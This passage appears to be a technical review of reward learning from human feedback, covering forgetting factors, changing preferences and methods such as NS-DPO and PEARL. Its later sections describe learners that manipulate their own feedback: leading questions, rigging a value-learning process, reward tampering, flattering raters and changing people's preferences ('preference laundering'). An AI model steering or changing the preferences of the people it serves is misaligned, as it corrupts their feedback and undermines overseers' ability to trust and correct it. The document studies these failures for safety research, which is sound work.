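*Goal-oriented inference of environment from redundant observations* (Takahashi, Fukai and colleagues, 2023) uses forgetting for this reason. Its simulated agent groups what it observes into a few states that matter for reward, and updates its belief every 500 steps. After each update it can't revise its view of earlier states, so mistakes build up. The forgetting rule discards up to 5% of the old evidence at a step, discarding the most when the agent's estimate fits the current observation badly and none when it fits perfectly. The agent did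 well, but the experiments compare it with a different model of the environment, not with the same agent without forgetting. The environment also changed every 5,000 trials, which is a separate reason to forget.

Whether forgetting helps depends on where the errors come from. If every update has the same bias, forgetting shrinks the good evidence and the bias together. In the cup example, a robot that ignores the normaliser subtracts 3.4 from its log odds for "horizontal" after each horizontal demonstration. With λ = 0.8, the log odds level off at −17 instead of falling without limit, but the robot is still almost certain of the wrong answer.

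Forgetting is more useful if old updates were less accurate than new ones. This can happen when a learner approximates the likelihood around its current best guess, because its first guesses are often poor. Even then, a learner that has stored the feedback can recompute its belief from the beginning, which removes the old errors and keeps the evidence. A robot that must respond while someone is pushing it may not have time for this, but it could do it between tasks.

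Sanati and colleagues demonstrated the problem by presenting the same four observations in different orders to three learners that were fitting a straight line. The exact Bayesian learner ended with the same belief each time, but the order changed the results of a learner with a simplified posterior and one trained by gradient descent.

They also found that neural networks trained most efficiently with a moderate amount of forgetting, even when the data came from an unchanging source. This is limited evidence for discounting older feedback, because they changed forgetting indirectly, through settings such as momentum and network size, and measured how quickly the training loss fell. Fast training on a regression task doesn't necessarily produce an accurate belief about a person's reward.

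### Later corrections that replace earlier ones

People sometimes overshoot when they correct a robot. If a person pushes the robot's arm too far from a laptop and then pushes it halfway back, the second push is a better guide to the distance they want. This example doesn't show that recent corrections should always count for more.

A forgetting factor discounts a correction according to its age, whether or not a later correction has replaced it. Suppose the person pushes the arm away from the wet patch, then away from the hat, and then stops it squashing the groceries. With λ = 0.8, the first push has only 64% of its original weight by the third correction, although the person has done nothing to take it back. In the laptop case, the same factor leaves the overshoot with 80% of its weight, which is probably too much.

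A sequence model handles both cases by inferring which θ makes sense of the whole series of pushes. An overshoot followed by a partial reversal suggests an intermediate distance, while three pushes that fix three separate problems are all informative. Final uses only the last path, which is the extreme case of letting later corrections replace earlier ones, and it does poorly when a person can fix only part of the problem at a time.

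### People who are still learning

A person with a fixed goal can still behave differently from one day to the next, for example because they are learning to use a new robot or finding out which kinds of music they enjoy. Discounting their early feedback seems natural.

*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) studies this with simulated people who don't know at first which actions lead to reward. They start with every action valued at zero and revise their estimates after each demonstration. They choose noisily, favouring the actions they currently think are best. The learner watches from the start. For each candidate θ, it works out what a person with that reward would have learned from the outcomes so far, and uses this to compute the likelihood of the next demonstration.

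In the simplest example, a person chooses between two actions. One usually yields an apple and the other a banana, but with probability ε the outcome is switched. Suppose a fruit the person likes is worth 1, the other is worth −1, and β is 1. The person has no experience, so they make the first choice at random, with equal odds. If it yields an apple, a person who likes apples repeats the action with probability 73%, and a person who likes bananas repeats it with probability 27%. The second choice therefore shifts the log odds of which fruit the person likes by 1, whatever the value of ε. A robot that mistook the novice for an expert would infer too much from the first choice. If ε were 0, it would become 88% sure of the person's favourite fruit, even though that choice was random.

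When ε is 0.5, both actions lead to the same mix of fruit, so the learner can't infer anything about the reward from an expert's choices. It can infer something from a novice's choices because the novice reacts to the fruit they happened to get. In a second environment, Giles and Chan built four reward functions under which a noisy expert behaves the same way. Even 500 demonstrations from the expert didn't help the learner tell them apart. With a novice and β = 5, the learner's probability for the true reward approached 1, because novices make different mistakes under the different rewards while they are learning.

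The main test used a 5 × 5 grid with one hole, two rewarded squares and 25 candidate reward functions, so a learner with no evidence would give the true one a probability of 4%. The researchers ran it 150 times with β = 2. After 181 demonstrations, a learner that treated the novice as an expert still gave the true reward function a probability barely above 4%. It did worst on the earliest demonstrations and improved as the person's behaviour stabilised.

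Modelling the novice as still learning worked much better than assuming an expert, even when some details of the model were wrong. One parameter, from 0 to 1, set how much the person judged an action by the rewards that actually followed it rather than by their existing estimate of what would follow. When its true value was 0.5, the reward learner gave the true reward a probability of at least 20% for any assumed value between 0 and 0.8. Only the most extreme mismatches were as bad as assuming an expert.

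A learner that treated a practised person as a novice did about as badly as one that treated a novice as practised, so it isn't safe to assume that everybody is learning. Novices also aren't always more informative than experts. In the grid, they could reveal more at β = 2, but experts revealed more at β = 10.

All the people in these experiments were simulated, and the learner usually had a correct model of how they learned. Giles and Chan acknowledge that real people may learn differently. The lists of candidate rewards were also short enough for exact inference, so it is unclear how well the method would scale.

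The experiments didn't include a learner that discounts old feedback, but they suggest when discounting would help. If a learner has to assume the person is an expert, the early demonstrations are the most misleading, so giving them less weight should help. Giles and Chan see their result as support for the common practice of letting people rehearse before researchers start collecting data. For a learner with the right model of the person, early demonstrations can be the most valuable, and discounting them would lose information. With one type of simulated novice, they contained a spike of information, probably because it is easier to trace a choice to a particular experience when the person has had only a few.

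*The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* indicates how much weight to give a block of old data that doesn't match the new data. The more the two differ, the less the old data should count, and the useful evidence in the old block levels off as the block grows. Suppose the learner is estimating two weights and the mismatch reduces predictive accuracy by 0.01 nats per observation. Then the old block should never count for more than about 100 observations. If it contained 1,000, the paper's formula gives a penalty of 7.6 nats for using it at full weight instead of the best weight.

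This supports giving a novice's first attempts less weight if the learner can't model how the novice improves. But exponential forgetting also discounts demonstrations given after the novice has become competent. After 100 demonstrations with λ = 0.8, the 90th has only 11% of its original weight, even if the person had mastered the task by the 20th. It is better to let β start low and rise with practice. Early demonstrations then count for less because the person was less reliable when they gave them, and later ones keep their full weight.

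### Step sizes that forget

A learner can discount old feedback even without an explicit forgetting factor. Many online methods store one estimate and move it a fixed fraction of the way towards the value implied by the latest feedback. If the fraction is 20%, the old estimate keeps 80% of its influence at each step, so feedback from ten events ago has 11% of the influence of the latest, as it would with a forgetting factor of λ = 0.8. The random error in the estimate also levels off at the same point, equivalent to averaging nine events. However, exponential forgetting pulls the learner back towards its original prior, while a fixed step gradually erases the influence of the starting point.

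Robots that learn from pushes can count older feedback for less. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues treat the reward weights as a hidden part of a dynamical system, and the person's pushes as information about them. The fast update rule that Losey and colleagues later set out multiplies the change in features by a constant and adds the result to the weights. Because the rule only adds, it would count every push equally if the size of each change did not depend on the current weights.

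The robot replans after each update, so the next push depends on what it has already learned. Suppose each extra unit of weight on clearance makes the robot plan a path 0.1 further from the wet patch, and the person always pushes it to the distance they want. If the robot's weight is 1 unit too low, the push increases the clearance by 0.1. The update multiplies that change by a constant, here 2, so the weight rises by 0.2 and closes 20% of the gap. Every later push also closes 20% of the remaining gap, so the effect of any earlier push, accidental or careful, shrinks by a fifth each time.

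If the goal is fixed, the remedy is to move a smaller fraction of the way toward each new signal. A learner that moves all the way to the first signal, half of the way to the second and a third of the way to the third ends up with the average of all the signals. The Kalman filter that Losey and O'Malley use does nearly the same thing when the weights don't change. In the earlier one-weight example, starting from a variance of 1, its first three steps cover 91%, 48% and 32% of the distance to each signal.

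## How should the learner update if the person's preferences change?

If a person's preferences change, evidence from before the change can mislead the learner. Suppose the owner of the grocery-carrying robot is careful at first and picks the slow path 20 times in a row, then becomes hurried and picks the fast path every time. With full memory, the robot's log odds reach 20 before the change, so it needs another 20 "fast" answers to get back to 50%. With a forgetting factor of λ = 0.8, the log odds reach only 4.9, and three "fast" answers bring the robot almost back to 50%. Noisier answers wouldn't change this comparison much, because they slow the rise and fall of the log odds equally.

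The forgetful robot reacts faster, but its error rate never falls below about 6% while the owner's preference stays the same. Suppose the robot makes one decision per answer, and the owner's preference changes once, after 20 noisy answers. By the same normal approximation as before, the robot with full memory makes about 22 wrong decisions in total after the change. The forgetful robot makes only about three extra mistakes because of the change, but it also makes about six per hundred decisions indefinitely, so after roughly 300 decisions it has made more mistakes in total. If the preference had changed after 500 answers, the robot with full memory would have made about 500 mistakes, and the forgetful robot would have had fewer in total for more than 8,000 decisions. Forgetting therefore helps most when changes are frequent or come after a long stable period.

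### Building change into the model

The learner can include the possibility of change in its model of the person instead of discounting old evidence. *BAM* (Nassar, Brennan and colleagues, 2022) sets out the general form of this approach. Before each feedback event, the learner works out how the reward function could have changed since the previous one, and uses the result as its prior.

In the simplest version, the owner switches between careful and hurried with a fixed probability h before each answer. If the robot's belief that the owner was careful is p, its belief just before the next answer is

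p′ = (1 − h)p + h(1 − p).

The first term covers an owner who was careful and stayed that way, and the second covers one who was hurried and switched. The robot then updates p′ on the answer as usual. In terms of the log odds L, the step before the answer is

L′ = log [((1 − h)e^L + h) / ((1 − h) + h e^L)].

When the robot is unsure and L is near zero, L′ is roughly (1 − 2h)L, so old evidence fades as it would with a forgetting factor of 1 − 2h. The evidence fades faster when the robot is nearly certain. L′ can never exceed log [(1 − h)/h], because however strong the past evidence was, the owner may have switched since. With h = 0.02, the robot loses about 4% of its log odds per event when it is unsure, and L′ can't rise above about 3.9.

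The table shows each robot's belief that the owner is still careful, after 20 "slow" answers followed by a run of "fast" ones:

| "Fast" answers so far | Full memory | Forgetting, λ = 0.8 | Switching model, h = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Over 99.99% | 99% | 99% |
| 1 | Over 99.99% | 95% | 92% |
| 2 | Over 99.99% | 80% | 77% |
| 3 | Over 99.99% | 52% | 54% |
| 4 | Over 99.99% | 28% | 30% |

The last two robots react at almost the same speed, but the ten uninformative questions that lowered the forgetful robot's probability from 95% to 58% would lower the switching model's only to 80%, which is correct if owners switch once in 50 events on average.

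Someone still has to choose h, but unlike λ = 0.8, which describes only what the learner does to its own beliefs, h describes the person, so researchers could measure it or the learner could infer it. If h and the rest of the model are right, this update is exact Bayesian inference, and no discounting rule can do better on average.

With more than two candidate rewards, the learner can assume that the person occasionally draws a new reward from the original prior, with probability s. The belief before the next event is then

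(1 − s) bₖ₋₁(θ) + s b₀(θ).

Exponential forgetting multiplies powers of the old belief and a broad prior, which flattens the old belief. Taking a weighted sum of the two distributions instead keeps the old peak as sharp as it was and reserves a small probability for other reward functions, which suits sudden changes in preferences.

For gradual drift, a Kalman filter like Losey and O'Malley's can add a little variance to each weight before every event. Its step size then stops shrinking and settles at a value K that satisfies

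K² / (1 − K) = drift variance per event / noise variance per signal.

A fixed step of 20% is right in the long run if the drift variance is 5% of the noise variance. A fixed step can be the best choice when the goal changes, even though it wastes evidence when the goal is stable.

### How people judge a changing goal

People face the same problem when they watch somebody act. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) tested whether a model in which goals can change predicts people's judgements. In the first experiment, 16 participants watched animated aliens move through a simple maze towards one of three marked goals. The animation paused partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was. The 99 animations varied the alien's path, the position of one goal, and whether a wall had a gap in it.

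The researchers compared these ratings with four models, all of which assumed that the alien chose its moves noisily but roughly efficiently:

- The fixed-goal model assumed that the alien kept one goal throughout.
- The changing-goal model added a switching parameter, the prior probability that the goal changes after each move.
- The subgoal model allowed for a stop on the way to the final goal.
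- The latest-move model set the switching parameter to 1, so only the most recent move counted.

In a second experiment, another 16 participants saw the whole path and then judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In a third, 23 participants watched an alien travel to a goal up to four times and predicted its route from a new starting place. The table gives the cross-validated correlation between each model's predictions and people's judgements.

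| Task | Fixed goal | Changing goal | Subgoal | Latest move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the current goal | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Judge an earlier goal | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Predict a new route | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

The changing-goal model, with a switching parameter of 0.25, fitted best on the first task. It was only slightly better than the latest-move model because most paths clearly indicated one goal. The two models' predictions differed when the recent moves were ambiguous. In some animations, the alien walked around the wall instead of through the gap, and its next few moves fitted goals A and B equally well. People rated A nearly twice as likely as B, since an alien heading for B would have used the gap. When the alien then turned towards B, they changed their minds at once. The latest-move model failed to predict the initial preference for A, and the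 fixed-goal model failed to predict the quick change to B.

The fixed-goal model also fitted best with a lower rationality coefficient than the changing-goal model (0.5 against 2.0), because it could only treat a change of direction as a mistake. A robot that assumes its owner's preferences are fixed could likewise mistake a change of mind for carelessness.

The third task shows the opposite danger, mistaking a stable preference for a changing one. Some aliens made a detour through the same spot from several starting points, and people inferred that the aliens meant to go there. The changing-goal model treated each detour as an arbitrary change of mind and predicted more such changes. A robot with this model might infer that its owner is fickle when the owner wants it to pass the sink on every trip.

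A learner could choose between such models by checking which one gives the observed behaviour the highest probability. Baker and colleagues did this for the paths in each experiment. The changing-goal model gave the paths the highest probability in the first two experiments, and the subgoal model did in the third. This matches the ranking based on people's judgements.

These results concern what observers assume, which seems to depend on the situation. On the second task the best switching parameter was 0.65. Switching may have seemed more likely to those participants because the researchers had told them that scientists weren't sure how the aliens decided where to go, and because they were looking back at a completed change of direction.

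### Letting the feedback set the rate of forgetting

A designer who can't specify how preferences change can let the learner adjust how quickly it forgets. *Bayesian Models of Data Streams with Hierarchical Power Priors* first justifies the exponential forgetting formula. Suppose the only constraint on the learner's belief about the current state of the world is that it shouldn't be too far from the old posterior, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The formula gives the least informative belief within that limit.

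The right λ depends on how large the limit is, which nobody knows in advance, so the paper infers λ from the data separately for each batch. λ goes up if the old belief fits the new batch better than the original prior does, and down if it fits worse.

A simplified version, in which λ is either 1 or 0 with equal probability, shows how much feedback this takes. Suppose the robot is 99% sure that its owner is careful. A "fast" answer has a 27% chance if the robot keeps that belief and a 50% chance if it starts again from equal priors. One "fast" answer is weak evidence of change, because a careful owner gives one fairly often. After it, the probability that the robot should start again rises only from 50% to 65%. After a batch of five "fast" answers, that probability rises to 97%.

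Estimating one λ for each batch still treats all the old feedback alike, but some people return to earlier preferences. An owner might be hurried on weekdays and careful at weekends, for example. Bayes with Adaptive Memory (BAM), a method from Nassar and colleagues, stores past observations and selects which ones to use each time new data arrive. It gives each old observation a weight of 0 or 1 and searches for the subset that best predicts the new data, with a penalty for moving far from the original prior. Twenty stored observations have more than a million possible subsets, so BAM uses a greedy search.

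In one test, a hidden probability rose and fell smoothly between 0.2 and 0.8 every 100 steps, and the learner saw 15 yes-or-no outcomes at each step. Ordinary Bayesian updating settled on the average probability, with very little uncertainty. A method that starts again whenever it detects a change followed the changes with a slight delay. BAM followed them without the delay because it could reuse data from earlier times when the probability had been similar.

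This approach uses the new data twice, once to select memories and once to update the belief, so it can overfit when there is little new data. Suppose the robot has stored 15 "slow" answers and five "fast" ones, and then hears one more "fast". Without the penalty, BAM would keep the five "fast" answers and drop the rest, because that set makes the new answer most likely. The robot would become 99.8% sure that its owner is hurried after one new answer, even though a careful owner would give that answer 27% of the time. The penalty is meant to prevent this, but the strength used in the test above (0.1) would be too weak. BAM therefore seems better suited to batches of feedback than to single corrections.

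### Weighting comparisons by age

Developers of language models often train on comparisons that people made over a long period. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, adapt a common training method to give the older ones less weight. The standard method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains a language model on pairs of answers without building a separate reward model. It treats the language model's own probabilities as a measure of reward:

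r(x, a) = τ log [π(a | x) / π_ref(a | x)] + a constant for each prompt.

Here x is the prompt, a is the answer, π is the model in training, π_ref is a fixed reference copy, and τ sets the scale. An answer has a high reward if training has made it more likely. The new method, NS-DPO, minimises the loss

−Σ λ^(T − tᵢ − 1) log σ(r(xᵢ, aᵢ) − r(xᵢ, aᵢ′)),

where aᵢ is the preferred answer, aᵢ′ is the rejected one, tᵢ is the time of the comparison, T is the present, and σ is the logistic function. The logarithm is the Bradley–Terry log likelihood, and the factor in front is exponential forgetting, which the paper writes with γ instead of λ. NS-DPO produces a single trained model, so it doesn't represent uncertainty about the reward.

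Son and colleagues prove a bound on regret for a simplified class of models with d weights. The bound depends on the drift budget B, the total distance that the true weights travel over the whole period. With n comparisons spread fairly evenly over time, regret grows no faster than

d × B^(1/2) × n^(−1/4),

ignoring constants and logarithms. Four times as much drift doubles the bound. Halving it takes 16 times as many comparisons, whereas standard bounds for stable preferences need only four times as many.

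To get this guarantee, the designer sets λ = 1 − √(B/(dT)), which requires knowing the total drift B. In the paper's synthetic test, eight weights made a quarter turn over 100 steps, so B was about 3.1 and the formula gives λ ≈ 0.94. NS-DPO was not very sensitive to this choice, predicting over 80% of preferences correctly for any λ from 0.5 to 0.97. The bound is less helpful if the person's preferences keep changing at a steady pace, because B then grows in proportion to n and the bound rises as comparisons accumulate. The bound shrinks only if B grows more slowly than the square root of n.

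The researchers also trained Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on three data sets with artificial drift. They measured how often each method predicted the current preference between two answers:

- In the first data set, preferences moved gradually from American survey opinions to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO scored above 60%, against about 55% for DPO. Adding the date to each prompt didn't noticeably help DPO.
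- In the second, the labels came from one automatic reward model up to a certain date and from another afterwards. NS-DPO stayed above 50% even when the switch reversed every preference, while DPO mostly learned the old ones.
- In the third, the labels switched from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety. NS-DPO led by as much as 20 points when the switch was strong and recent. With a gradual change, it led by more than 10.

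In the third set, however, the researchers used the timing of the switch to choose λ. Their formula gives λ = 0.76 for a switch at step 81 of 100, and 0.91 for one at step 51. A developer with real data wouldn't know when the switch happened, or even whether there had been one.

NS-DPO matched DPO when preferences didn't change, even though it discounts older data. It discounts by time step, and each step contained about 100 comparisons, so with λ = 0.95 the weighted data were still worth about 3,900 of the original 10,000 comparisons, which was apparently enough. Forgetting did more harm in the grocery robot example because the robot had the equivalent of only nine answers.

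### When only some preferences change

A person who starts to want longer answers from a chatbot probably still wants accurate ones, but uniform forgetting discards what the learner knows about both preferences. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) proposes a method that makes the learner less certain only where its predictions have failed.

PEARL chooses which of several AI-written responses to show a user, and sees a rating only for the one it picks. A small neural network predicts the ratings. PEARL describes each user and response by a feature vector g, and keeps a matrix A that summarises the vectors it has already seen. Its uncertainty about a new response is

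σ = √(gᵀ A⁻¹ g).

Each rating normally reduces uncertainty along g, and in earlier methods of this kind that uncertainty could never increase again. If the prediction error e exceeds that user's running average, PEARL then adds η e² g gᵀ to A⁻¹, where η is a small constant, and caps the result at the initial uncertainty.

Suppose A⁻¹ has a value of 0.010 for both length and formality. The user then gives a rating with an error of 0.5 to a response whose feature vector is (1, 0), which involves only length. With η = 0.01, the value for length rises to about 0.012 and the value for formality stays the same. PEARL picks the response with the highest sum of predicted rating and an exploration bonus, which grows with both σ and the recent error for that user, so it becomes more likely to try responses of different lengths. The extra uncertainty affects only what PEARL tries next. The network learns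 the new preference separately, by training on recent ratings.

If s of d directions are stale and the uncertainty is similar in all d, uniform forgetting has to add d/s times as much total uncertainty as forgetting only in the stale directions to have the same effect on them. With five stale directions out of 128, that is about 25 times as much.

The researchers tested PEARL on PRISM, a data set in which 1,500 people rated responses from 21 language models. To simulate a change in preferences, they inverted all the ratings of some users after the initial training. The table gives the average rating of the chosen responses, on a scale from 0 to 1, after ten passes through the data.

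| Users with inverted ratings | PEARL | PEARL without the added uncertainty | Always picking the top prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.651 | 0.649 | 0.631 |
| 50% | 0.641 | 0.616 | 0.601 |
| 75% | 0.667 | 0.640 | 0.621 |

When no users' preferences were inverted, PEARL scored 0.681 and always picking the top prediction scored 0.684, a difference that could be due to chance. When 75% of users had changed preferences, a model that stopped learning after the initial training scored 0.480, lower than picking at random (0.537).

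The ten passes matter because users had only about three interactions each, and a real user wouldn't repeat them. After a single pass, PEARL was 4.7 points ahead of always picking the top prediction when 75% of users were inverted, roughly level at 50%, and 1.3 points behind at 25%. When the change was gradual, PEARL led by 3.6 points after ten passes, but only 0.2 points of that lead came from the added uncertainty.

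Uniform forgetting did worse in these tests. With half the users inverted, discounting A by a factor of 0.99 at each interaction scored 0.581, and the best method that kept only recent data scored 0.560. But all users share A, so a rating keeps only 37% of its weight after the next 100 ratings, nearly all of which come from other people. Uniform forgetting might do better with a separate rate for each person.

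The experiment also doesn't test the case that motivates the method, in which a user changes their mind about length but keeps their views on accuracy. Instead, the researchers inverted every rating from each affected user. PEARL did show an advantage when some users changed and others didn't, but its trigger detects change crudely. It fired in about 40% of interactions, as one might expect from a rule that responds to any error above the recent average.

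### How fast do real preferences move?

None of these experiments measures how quickly real preferences change. Son and colleagues chose when and how far their labels would shift, and their steady move from American to German opinion over 100 steps doesn't correspond to any real period. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy chose what share of users would have their preferences inverted. The switching parameters that Baker and colleagues fitted describe what observers expect of animated aliens.

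*PEARL* presents one finding as evidence that real preferences change only partly. After the inversion, the model made larger errors for users who had said in a survey that they cared about helpfulness, fluency or factuality, but not for those who cared about creativity. The correlations were weak, between 0.13 and 0.18. More importantly, the change was artificial and covered all of a user's ratings, so the pattern indicates which survey answers go with clear preferences in the ratings, not which preferences shift over time.

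To measure the rate directly, researchers could ask the same people the same questions at different intervals. They would have to separate change from noise. An owner with β = 1 who never changes gives the same answer twice only 61% of the time. If the owner switches with probability h before each event, the chance that two answers k events apart agree is

0.5 + 0.107 × (1 − 2h)ᵏ.

With h = 0.02, agreement falls from 61% for immediate repeats to 55% for repeats 20 events apart. Detecting that difference reliably would take about a thousand pairs of answers at each interval. Questions with an obvious answer for each type of owner would work much better. If the owner almost never makes mistakes on them, agreement falls from nearly 100% to 72%, and a few dozen pairs could be enough to detect that drop.

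Even then, a person's answers to a repeated question could agree less over time for other reasons. People who remember their first answer may repeat it without thinking, which inflates agreement when the question is repeated soon and makes later answers look like a change of mind. New users may still be finding out what they like. The learner may also have influenced the person's preferences, and repeated questions alone can't distinguish that from a change that would have happened anyway.

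## What if the learner can influence the feedback it receives?

A learner's behaviour can shape the feedback it later learns from. The grocery-carrying robot could affect its owner's answers in three ways. It could choose a question that careful and hurried owners answer differently, which is good practice. It could steer the owner towards one answer, for example by asking about speed when they are late for work. Or it could change what the owner wants by delivering quickly until they lose patience with slow deliveries.

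A robot that steers its owner's feedback ends up with a wrong belief about the owner, whose preferences stay the same. If it changes those preferences instead, its belief about them may be correct, which makes the problem harder to detect. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for a gradual version of this change, in which a system works its own objectives into users' preferences while appearing to serve them.

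### Conservation of expected evidence

A Bayesian learner can expect a question to make it more certain, but it can't expect the answer to move its belief in a particular direction. If it averages its possible future beliefs, weighting each by the chance of the answer that leads to it, it gets back its current belief:

Σ P(c | Q) × b(θ | c) = Σ P(c | Q, θ) × b(θ) = b(θ).

Both sums run over the possible answers c. The first step substitutes Bayes' rule, which cancels P(c | Q), and the second holds because the probabilities of the answers sum to one. The result is called conservation of expected evidence, and the earlier test for forgetting relied on it.

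Suppose the robot initially considers its owner equally likely to be careful or hurried, and would receive more reward if the owner turned out to be hurried. It can ask its usual neutral question or a leading one. The leading question gets the answer "fast" from 80% of careful owners and 95% of hurried ones.

| Question | Answer | Chance of this answer | Belief that the owner is careful |
|---|---|---|---|
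| Neutral | Slow | 50% | 73% |
| Neutral | Fast | 50% | 27% |
| Leading | Slow | 12.5% | 80% |
| Leading | Fast | 87.5% | 46% |

The average belief is 50% for both questions. The leading question makes "fast" much more likely, but a robot that allows for the wording treats that answer as weak evidence.

Now suppose the robot's update rule ignores the question's wording, but its planner accounts for how the wording affects people's answers. Each answer of "fast" lowers the belief to 27%, as if the question had been neutral, and the average belief falls to 33%. The planner can therefore predict that asking the leading question will, on average, make the robot more confident that its owner is hurried.

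### How a learner can rig its own conclusions

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, argued that agents have a motive to manipulate how they learn their values, because the values they will learn can conflict with their current ones. In one example, a household robot could specialise in cooking or washing, and initially believes that the cooking and washing rewards are equally likely to be right. Cooking two pizzas is worth 1 under the cooking reward, washing off a mud splatter is worth 0.5 under the washing reward, and each turn subtracts 0.05. The robot learns which reward is right from levers it can set itself, and it scores each plan using the belief it will hold about the rewards at the end of that plan.

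| Plan | Reward if cooking is right | Reward if washing is right | The robot's own score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook, then stop | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| Cook, wash, then stop | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Cook, then set the lever to "cooking" | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.80 |

The robot picks the third plan, although the second is better under either reward. Setting the lever gives the robot no information about what anyone wants and only justifies the cooking it has already done.

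*Reward/value learning for reinforcement learning* defines a learning process as any rule that turns a complete history of actions and observations into probabilities over reward functions. This definition is broad enough to include the household robot. The history includes the learner's own actions, so its policy can determine its conclusion. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) calls a process riggable if the reward function the learner expects to end up with depends on its policy. The robot's process would be unriggable if, instead of setting a lever, it had to ask an owner who had already decided. Its expected final probability would then be 50% whether or not it planned to ask.

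Armstrong and colleagues trained simulated agents that could ask a parent whether to become a banker, worth 10, or a doctor, worth 1. When an agent knew that both parents would say "doctor", it avoided asking and went straight for the banker's money. It scored this plan at 4.9, but the true reward was −0.1. When it knew that its mother would say "banker", it still went to ask her, because only her answer could settle its reward function. This earned 9.5, whereas going directly to the money would have earned 9.9.

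Conservation of expected evidence doesn't rule out every kind of manipulation. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two rewards, so that it earns a point when its opponent wins. Each reward function still has a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable, but the agent will swap them because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

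They therefore define a stricter standard, under which a learning process is uninfluenceable if the correct reward depends only on facts about the environment that the agent is trying to discover. One way to meet it is to use the feedback the person would have given under a fixed default policy. For example, an agent told to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope in an hour can write the reward itself. It gains nothing by doing so if its goal is instead the reward that person would have written had nobody switched the agent on.

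### Does a cooperative game prevent rigging?

In a discussion of *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?*, Rohin Shah replied that the problem can't arise in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In this game, also called an assistance game, the person knows the reward function and the robot doesn't, but both try to maximise it. The reward function stays the same throughout an episode, so a robot following its best policy must treat it as an unknown fact and obey conservation of expected evidence.

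Shah traces rigging to designs with two separate parts, an estimator with a fixed update rule and an actor that chooses actions to get high scores from it. If the actor has information that the estimator lacks, it can feed the estimator misleading data. This happened with the leading question because the planner accounted for the wording and the update rule didn't.

A robot trained in the game could still be badly wrong about a real person. Shah imagines one that gives someone heroin to find out whether they like it, hears them ask for more, and concludes that they do. It is wrong because it assumes that people's requests reflect what they really want. It doesn't give the person the drug to change its own estimate.

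Armstrong argues in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* that the difficulty moves into the assumptions that link behaviour to reward. Suppose the robot learns that a person would refuse heroin if asked, but would ask for more after a forced dose. If the robot assumes that people know their own reward function, it must find a reward function that fits both facts. One candidate penalises heroin if the robot asks first and rewards it if the robot forces the first dose. A robot that believed this would conclude that forcing the drug on the person was the best plan, even though no part of the robot had deceived another.

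Forbidding all influence would be too strict. Armstrong also describes a person who feels sick at the thought of strawberries but would come to love them after a few tries. Gentle persuasion seems fine here, but the sequence of refusal, exposure and enthusiasm is the same as with heroin. To tell the two cases apart, the robot needs assumptions about consent and acceptable persuasion.

In the comments, Shah agreed that assuming people are rational would probably be unsafe, but said the original point was only about rigging. Armstrong accepted that a learner can't rig a process it can't influence, but warned that some riggable processes look like ordinary Bayesian updating, such as a learner that starts with even odds on two rewards and updates on whatever its programmer says. Shah's argument therefore rules out one motive for manipulation, but a poor model of the human can still lead the robot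 to harmful conclusions.

A model of how feedback depends on the true reward is hard to get right. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that the robot never observes the true reward, so it can't learn this dependence from its own data. A designer has to specify the likelihood, and the usual noisily rational model doesn't cover feedback that the robot has corrupted.

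Shah's argument also requires the reward to stay fixed during an episode. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets the person's preference change between rounds and bases both players' reward on the current one. This is harmless unless the assistant can affect the next preference, in which case it may be able to get more reward by changing what the person prefers.

### Initial, current or later preferences?

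Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this case by letting the AI's actions affect the person's reward function as well as the outside world. In their main example, a recommender system can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first, Bob rates each step without them at 10 and each step with them at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates the same steps at −100 and 100. Over three steps, the best plan depends on which version of Bob does the scoring:

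| Preferences used for scoring | Never show them | Always show them |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's initial preferences | 30 | −300 |
| Bob's preferences at each step | 30 | 100 |
| Bob's final preferences | 30 | 300 |

Scoring a learner by the person's final preferences gives it an incentive to influence those preferences, even in a single step. Carroll and colleagues argue that standard training of language models on human comparisons resembles this objective, because people judge an answer after reading it. A model can then score higher by winning the rater over with flattery or an authoritative tone.

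Acting on initial preferences gives the right result for Bob only if the system learned them before he changed. If it learned them afterwards, it would keep him a conspiracy theorist. Acting on initial preferences can also lead to lasting unhappiness. In another example, Derek dreams of being a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that acted on his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one.

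The mathematics alone doesn't determine which preferences should count. Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once she is energised she is glad of the nudges. Her example has the same structure and numbers as Bob's, yet many people would approve of nudging Diana but not of converting Bob. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each one either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious. The most cautious objective allows a plan only if every version of the person would consider it at least as good as the system doing nothing. For both Bob and Diana, only doing nothing meets that condition.

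### Does discounting create a motive to change people?

A learner that gives recent feedback the most weight will soon adopt a person's new preferences, even if the learner caused them to change. If it also plans ahead using its future reward estimates, discounting older feedback lets it benefit sooner from manipulating the person.

In a variant of the earlier example, the owner still answers "slow" 20 times before becoming hurried, but the robot now causes the change. As soon as the robot starts taking the fast path, the owner becomes hurried and answers "fast" after every trip. A careful owner values a slow trip at 1 and a fast trip at 0, while a hurried owner values a fast trip at 3. The robot scores each trip by the reward function with the highest posterior probability at the time.

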